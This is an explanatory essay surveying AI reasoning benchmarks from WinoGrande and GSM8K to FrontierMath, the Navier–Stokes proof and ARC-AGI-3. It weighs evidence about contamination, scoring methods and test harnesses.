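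WinoGrande was meant to correct inflated scores, but it also worked very well as training data. RoBERTa reached 90.1% on the original schemas after being fine-tuned on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues themselves warned that the improvement might partly reflect biases the datasets shared.

The filter also weakened Levesque's original safeguard, because it sometimes removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% and also found badly written questions, including one about square tablecloths whose wording gave away the answer. By 2021 a fine-tuned model had scored above 91% on WinoGrande as well.

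Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, made better use of the twins. The usual scoring gave a model credit for each sentence separately, so a model that ignored the changed word could still collect half the points. They gave a point only if the model got both sentences right, which reduces the score from pure guessing from 50% to 25%. They also ran two controls with sentences that no person could answer. In one they deleted both nouns, leaving something like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other they kept only the part of the sentence that contained the pronoun. The table gives the results for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande:

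| What the model saw | Single sentences correct | Both twins correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original schemas, full text | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original schemas, nouns deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Original schemas, pronoun part only | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande, full text | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande, nouns deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande, pronoun part only | 53.1% | 22.3% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

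On the original schemas, the model did clearly better than chance even when the question made no sense, so some of those sentences contained clues that the experts who wrote them had missed. WinoGrande had far fewer of these clues, which suggests that its filter worked.

The drop from 89.7% to 79.4% matches 136 pairs with 28 wrong answers, each in a different pair. Twins have opposite answers, so a model that gets one right and the other wrong has chosen the same noun both times. In about a fifth of the pairs, then, changing the crucial word did not change the model's choice. In the rest it did, so the model must have used more than the surrounding context. The scores don't show whether it used knowledge about permits and suitcases or subtler associations between words.

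Elazar and colleagues also tested how much common-sense knowledge the models had before fine-tuning. They filled in the pronoun and hid the special word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ...". With paired scoring, every model they tried performed at chance. They concluded that most of the progress came from training on tens of thousands of similar questions, which is a poor way to acquire common sense because there are too many everyday facts to cover. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning produced much of the improvement. It is weaker evidence that the original models lacked the knowledge, since they may have had it but been unable to use it in this format. It also provides little evidence about later models that needed no such training.

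### What the designers concluded

The designers accepted that machines had beaten the challenge. Kocijan and colleagues say that it was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to resolve the pronouns because people seem to use it. They now call this a mistake, since a computer may do the same task in another way.

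They also criticize the test's coverage and marking. A few hundred sentences touch only a small part of everyday knowledge, and just one schema involves reasoning about what someone else believes or knows. The designers had decided not to ask for explanations because they saw no clear way to mark them. When other researchers later built datasets of explanations, models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right reason for it.

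The most useful part of their argument is that knowledge should transfer between tasks. A large object won't fit into a small container, whether it is a trophy in a suitcase or milk in a bottle. Someone who knows this can use it to follow a story, pack a box or program a robot that loads containers. A model with the same knowledge should be able to use it for more than resolving pronouns, and a test could check whether it does. Kocijan and colleagues therefore favour longer tasks, free-form answers and interactive questioning, even though these are harder to mark. Such tests would bring back some of the human judgement that Levesque had tried to avoid.

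They also wrote in 2022 that language models often gave nonsensical answers and that common sense remained a major unsolved problem. That description of the models is now badly out of date. Their point about the test is still right, because improving the models doesn't make the old questions a better measure.

Later models have done well on WinoGrande without fine-tuning on it. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which saw a few examples in its prompt, and 83.7% for Google's Gemma 2 27B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show what the strongest systems of late 2026 can do. The scores also count each sentence separately, without Elazar's stricter rule about twins. *WinoWhat* also paraphrased all 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, keeping the meaning and the answer, and every model it tested did significantly worse on the paraphrases. The researchers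 searched the models' training data for the test items and found that memorisation had little effect on the scores, so the models were sensitive to the wording for some other reason.

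## Mathematics: from school word problems to proved theorems

The answer to a school word problem is usually a single number, so a computer can mark it and a guess is very unlikely to be right. In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 such problems, with 1,319 reserved for testing. In one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver must find how many pages he writes in a year (624). The arithmetic is easy, but the solver has to work out which operations to use and in what order, so researchers treated the scores as a measure of reasoning.

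By June 2024 the best models scored above 95%. Some researchers checked whether those scores were genuine, while others moved on to harder mathematics.

### Contamination and a freshly written test

GSM8K's questions and answers are on the internet, so a model may have been trained on them and may repeat an answer it could not have worked out. Outsiders can rarely check for this contamination directly, because most companies do not publish their training data. Developers commonly delete training text that shares long runs of words with a known test, but a reworded copy can get past that filter.

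*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared each model's scores on GSM8K with its scores on GSM1k, a new test written by people that no model could have seen. The comparison is fair only if the tests are equally hard, so the writers studied GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a set number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. They also dropped problems until the answers in the two tests were of similar size, which left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

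GSM1k seems to have matched GSM8K well. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was if anything slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021 did about equally well on both.

Some newer models were less accurate on the new test than on GSM8K, by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions also tended to have larger gaps between the two scores, which suggests that they had partly memorised GSM8K. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or no gap.

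A contaminated model may still be able to solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on them but still solved more than half. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had also seen GSM8K but no longer depended on it. They point out that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the training data for its largest model alone.

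### The same question with different numbers

Five months later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) introduced a check that researchers can repeat as often as they like. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question test, all requiring the same reasoning.

Of the 25 models, 21 had a score on the original questions towards the high end of their range on the new versions, as contamination would predict. GPT-4o scored only negligibly lower on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names, and adding clauses to the question lowered it further.

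Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much scores varied between versions. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. If a solver has an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the numbers, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. Random slips could therefore produce the whole spread, which makes it weaker evidence of fragile reasoning than it seems. They are much less likely to explain why 21 of 25 models did better on the original questions.

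In another variation, the researchers added an irrelevant remark to each question. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Every model did worse on questions like this, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%.

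Llama 3 8B and a Phi-3 model did not improve when Mirzadeh and colleagues first showed them eight worked examples that ignored irrelevant remarks. This weakens the objection that subtracting an unneeded number is a reasonable guess about what the examiner wants, since school problems rarely include one. The results support the claim that models of 2024 often turned a phrase into an arithmetic operation without checking whether the phrase mattered. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

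Mistakes of this kind are now harder to find. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly got one GSM8K question wrong in May 2026, but that question is accidentally tricky and people get it wrong too. Some models recommended walking instead of driving to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Models had come close to the average human score on SimpleBench, which collects questions of this type.

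### The Illusion of Thinking

With GSM8K nearly saturated, developers began to report scores on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and the questions are new each year. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that people had done better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models had done worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. The researchers wanted tests whose difficulty they could control, so they turned to puzzles.

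The best known of these, the Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The solver must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to its destination, and moves the n − 1 smaller discs on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

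Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models on puzzles. Each model had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond some level of difficulty, accuracy fell to zero for both. As puzzles approached that level, the reasoning models wrote shorter reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers saw these results as signs of a fundamental limit.

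Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, argued that the limit came mostly from the experiment. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, and the main models in the study could produce at most 64,000. The table shows how quickly the list of moves exceeds that maximum. The last column gives the chance that a solver with 99.9% accuracy per move produces a perfect list.

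| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1.7% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

With 13 or more discs, no model could fit the full answer into 64,000 tokens, even if it knew how to solve the puzzle. The simulator would have scored it zero, the same as a model that didn't know how. Some models also stopped on their own. One described the pattern and wrote that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long".

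Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. The two tests measure different things, since a model can know a procedure without being able to carry it out for hundreds of steps.

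Lawsen's most damaging point was that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted every one as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised the puzzle as impossible would have scored zero.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to remove the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their main claim, because the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. Accuracy on Hanoi collapsed at around seven or eight discs, where the answer takes only a few thousand tokens. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Lawsen had acknowledged that most models collapsed well below the output limit, and suggested that they were ending their answers early. Stopping early could explain an incomplete list of moves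 but not an illegal move. Many models also failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), an independent replication, supported parts of both arguments. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so output length was no longer an obstacle. The model still began to fail at about eight discs. On solvable river crossings, it reliably succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes more moves but leaves much more room for error, so the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty.

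The problem persists to some extent in later models. In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues reported in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that accuracy dropped sharply on nine kinds of puzzle for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected a model that really reasoned to get worse gradually, and took a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching. That inference is unsafe because, as the table above shows, a solver that knows the algorithm perfectly but slips once in a thousand moves will usually succeed with eight discs and almost always fail with twelve.

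*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that two leading models solved 1% of the deepest problems without tools and 88% when they could write and run code.

Reasoning models of 2025, working without tools, made mistakes in long exact procedures well before they ran out of space, even when they were given the algorithm. That finding survived the criticism. It shows a weakness in execution, but it doesn't show that the models couldn't reason, because a person who fully understands the Tower of Hanoi may also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves.

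### Marking answers and marking proofs

The Hanoi simulator checked every step, but exams like the AIME score only the final number. Mathematicians care mainly about the proof, and a model can reach the right number through a faulty argument, or by noticing a pattern in small cases without proving that it continues.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Expert judges marked the full written proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%, although models of this type were doing well on the AIME.

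Marking may not explain the whole difference, because the problems differ too. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who has helped select competition problems, describes the main idea of an AIME question as almost always obvious to anyone who has seen enough similar ones. The hard part is calculating correctly in about 12 minutes. Problems that require a proof usually need more original ideas, and the post's author found it surprisingly hard to write creative problems with numerical answers.

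The low scores on proofs did not last. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models. Epoch AI considers the event a useful precedent for evaluating AI because official judges applied the same criteria to AI solutions as to human ones. Mathematicians had developed those criteria over decades.

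### FrontierMath and its corrections

Epoch AI had already tried another way to make the test harder. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a set of original problems by expert mathematicians on 8 November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. Most of the problems are private. A model may run code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point if the answer is right, and nobody marks the argument behind it.

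OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to many of the problems and solutions, which raises the possibility of contamination. Epoch AI therefore withholds some solutions from OpenAI and compares models' scores on the two sets of problems, much as Zhang and colleagues compared GSM8K with GSM1k. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4 it solved 25% and 55%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the check found no sign of an unfair advantage, but with so few problems it could have missed a moderate one.

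Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, leaving 338.

The problems contained errors even though experts wrote them. One of the first public examples included a formula that made no sense as stated, and its author thanked the LessWrong reader who pointed it out. The review led to changes in 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 had wrong answers in the key, a perfect solver would have scored 62%. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old version of Tier 4 may therefore have understated its ability.

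The corrected Tier 4 did not stay difficult for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98%, or about one problem missed.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The usual reasoning test consists of written questions that are easy to mark and that experts can answer within hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI declared this recipe obsolete. One alternative is to use problems that no person has solved. This also removes the simplest form of contamination, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. Epoch AI had already begun collecting such problems, and its *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits the first solution to GPT-5.4 Pro, which Kevin Barreto and Liam Price prompted.

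Researchers can be wrong about which problems are unsolved. Thomas Bloom keeps an online catalogue of the hundreds of problems that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI's then vice president of science claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions in published papers that Bloom did not know about. The solutions were correct and finding them was useful, but the claim was wrong about how the model got them.

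For a more careful test, Bloom chose 68 difficult and important Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. The answers had to be proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote the proof. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, and a bug in Lean could in principle let a false proof through. Epoch AI expects such errors to be very rare (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

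Lean also makes the task harder. One AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not yet contain. A model can therefore find a proof and still score zero because its budget runs out before it finishes translating the proof into Lean.

Epoch AI let every model try each problem once and capped a try at $300 and three days. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total. Epoch AI publishes these failures and costs because AI companies had released impressive proofs but disclosed little about the experiments that produced them. A company that announces ten proofs may have tried twenty problems or a thousand. The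 proofs are equally correct either way, but a model that solved ten of twenty problems is much more likely to solve the next one than a model that solved ten of a thousand.

Even so, progress was quick. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most famous of the year's computer-checked proofs concerns the motion of fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density, with suitable units, they are

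∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0.

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f an outside force. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a prize of $1 million. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. A solver can win by proving any one of four statements. Two of them, A and B, are that smooth flows with no outside force stay smooth. The other two, C and D, are that a flow can break down, possibly under a smooth outside force.

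On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. It describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. It is easy to write down a velocity that becomes infinite and use the equation to calculate the force required, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's solution, the terms that become infinite cancel precisely enough that the force stays smooth.

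An internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra found the proof. About 10,000 copies of it worked at once, exchanging messages and running code, and reached the result about 88 hours after the effort began. Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

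Shortcuts matter less for proved theorems than for school word problems. A right answer on GSM8K is interesting mainly as evidence of how the model would do on other questions, so it loses much of its value if the model had memorised it. A theorem is valuable in itself, and the Lean proof shows that C and D are true whether the model reached them by insight, by trying millions of dead ends or by borrowing an idea.

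Mathematicians could still question whether C and D were the problem they cared about. Scientific American reported that the problem was solved as written, but that many experts had imagined it without the outside force. This objection resembles the usual dispute over moved goalposts, but further mathematics could answer it. According to the mathematician Terence Tao, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any force on 20 November.

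Buckmaster and Alpöge were also at the centre of a dispute about the September proof. They had been working privately on related equations with several language models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Quanta Magazine reports that they announced their own results 12 hours before OpenAI did. These included blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. The results built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, to whom Buckmaster gives much of the credit.

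OpenAI acknowledges that it began its effort after its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set their new model to work on all the open ones, and later realised the rumour concerned Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded with a forced flow, because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing that route. He asked whether the model had looked at user data and was told it had not. He says he got no answer when he asked whether it had been trained on his Codex sessions. He has said that he doesn't know whether OpenAI used his data and is not accusing anyone.

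OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It assigned different groups of agents to statements A, B, C and D, so the forced version was included from the start. It also argues that the proofs differ significantly, and that its own Euler result, which the agents found while working on Navier–Stokes, needs no outside force. The company recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem and said it would not claim the prize.

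OpenAI said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. The two statements are compatible because the second covers only two months. If the second is right, the pair's mid-August breakthrough on the Euler equations could not have reached the model through those prompts, but their earlier work on the same programme might have reached it.

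The proof also doesn't show how much of the achievement belongs to the model. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the success with Euler. They gave those agents the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group to another. Lean can verify the proof without any record of who contributed what. Investigators would need OpenAI's training records to find out whether Buckmaster's earlier sessions played a part.

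## ARC-AGI: three versions of a puzzle test, 2019 to 2026

A model that does well in mathematics may have learned a lot of mathematics in training, so its score reflects both that knowledge and any ability it has to handle something new. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test meant to isolate that ability. Researchers now call it ARC-AGI-1, after its original name, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. It has had two successors, and by late 2026 the leading models could score above 90% on all three tests, although on the newest one this depended on the software around them.

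### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with training data or hand-written rules. A program can play go better than any human and still be unable to learn another game. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task that a system masters earns it

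difficulty / (priors + experience).

Difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered before. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system started with, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The system's intelligence is its average learning efficiency over a wide range of tasks. If one player needed a hundred games to become good at go and another needed a hundred million, the first learned far more efficiently, even if they now play equally well.

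A test of this kind has to limit both priors and experience. Each ARC task comes with only a few examples and is unique, so practice on other tasks should help little. The tasks avoid language and rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as object persistence and simple geometry.

In each ARC-AGI-1 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models receive the grids as numbers, one for each colour. In this made-up task, much smaller than a real one, 0 is an empty cell, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

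| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, before | 3 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 |
| Example 1, after | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 6 |
| Example 2, before | 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 |
| Example 2, after | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 | 0 6 0 |
| Test, before | 6 0 3 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 |

The coloured cells seem to fall until they reach the bottom row or land on another cell. In the first example both cells reach the bottom row. In the second, the green cell stops on top of the magenta one, which rules out a rule that moves everything to the bottom row. In the test grid, the magenta cell at the top left lands on the green cell below it, so the answer is 0 0 0, then 6 0 0, then 3 0 3.

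A solver that looked only at the numbers could find another rule, sorting each column from smallest to largest. Sorting fits both examples but gives the wrong answer on the test, because it puts the 6 below the 3. If the test column had held green above magenta, sorting would also have given the right answer, and no one could have told from the score which rule the solver used. For this reason, researchers have since asked models to state their rules.

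### The first two versions

Chollet co-founded the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, usually called ARC Prize, in 2024 to run the tests. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

Programs did much worse. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations for one that fitted the examples. Because people had supplied the operations, the program had little to learn. Language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Competition entries did better that year, reaching 53.5% with the help of test-time training, in which a network briefly trains on each puzzle's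 examples before it answers.

On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced results for a preview of o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The model scored 75.7% within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that the blogger Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said the result showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models". He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks.

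ARC-AGI-2 was released in March 2025. It kept the grids but required longer reasoning, with rules that apply in sequence or depend on what a symbol stands for. People needed about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on the first version, and each task was solved by at least two untrained people. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported a best competition score of 24% and a best score for a commercial model of 37.6%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

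The foundation suspects that some of this progress came from practice on similar puzzles. Its test tasks are private, which keeps a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these puzzles, the private tasks would no longer be very new to the model, so it would earn much less credit for solving them under Chollet's formula.

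*ARC-AGI-3* cites a passage of reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colour codes, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. This is strong evidence that ARC tasks were in Gemini's training data, which is unsurprising because anyone can download the puzzles. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on generated puzzles, or how much lower its score would have been without that exposure.

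### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, replaced the still grids with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players aren't told the controls, the rules or the goal, so they have to explore to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning, then plan a way to get there. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't help. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

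The designers tried to make each game unlike the others. To check this, they asked whether one program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some luck on the introductory levels.

The score measures how much experience a player needs. If a typical human completes a level in *h* actions and the AI system takes *a* actions, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)². With a human baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A cap slightly above 100% prevents one lucky exploit from dominating. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. Only moves in the game count as actions,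 and the system has unlimited time to think between them.

To set the baseline, ARC Prize paid more than 450 members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without training. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At launch, ARC Prize had used the second-best player's number of actions, but it switched to the median within weeks because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the switch and a higher cap together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

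ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The best model in the technical report, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The human score of 100% means that at least two people finished each game. A typical person doesn't finish every game. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while 12 of the 14 who tried another did not.

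The squaring also makes very low AI scores ambiguous. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using five times as many actions as the baseline, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or 0.27%. The test stops a model at about five times the baseline. A score below 1% could therefore mean that a model understood nothing or that it made a slow start in many games. ARC Prize's recordings of the games help to distinguish between the two.

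### Why the models kept starting again

The foundation studied 160 recordings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes one game in which Opus finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported the active character. The level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but Opus never recovered in the next level, which depended on matching shapes and pushing objects.

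In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble condensing its observations into a theory, while Opus settled too firmly on wrong theories.

OpenAI's researchers attributed some of the confusion to another cause, the harness, which is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and may use during a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids.

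In July 2026 OpenAI researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that the company uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history when space runs out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The researchers estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

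Both runs used the same network, so the 13.3% score understated what it could do. Poor memory may likewise have hidden what Piaget's infants knew. Forgetting its reasoning after each move could also explain why GPT-5.5 kept returning to ideas it had rejected, but the recordings alone can't show whether this explanation or ARC Prize's is right.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its score. It reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so the contribution of each is unclear. The 38.3% is also not comparable with official scores from the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps unpublished but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. ARC Prize's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder.

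### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize kept its harness simple so that scores would reflect the models rather than the engineering done to prepare them for the test. In early trials, a Duke University team built a harness that let a model search its game history with code. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize argues that a future AGI shouldn't need such help, since people who take the test at its testing centre don't get any.

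*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) went further, with a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. With Claude models, the harness scored 99% on the public games, although a second model replayed any game that scored below 80, and the better score counted. The models were unchanged, so a score like this is evidence that they had more ability than the official test revealed, but some of the credit belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

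This is a good argument against adding game-playing strategies to a harness. It is weaker against memory settings that contain nothing about the games and that OpenAI uses for ordinary work, since the human testers could remember their recent thoughts.

ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that standard settings were the fairest way to compare companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes another dispute, over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's model that lacked features available in Claude's interface. If so, the common harness did not restrict every model equally. In September 2026 ARC Prize decided to report two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness lets each company's model use the memory features designed for it.

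### GPT-6 Astra's results and notes

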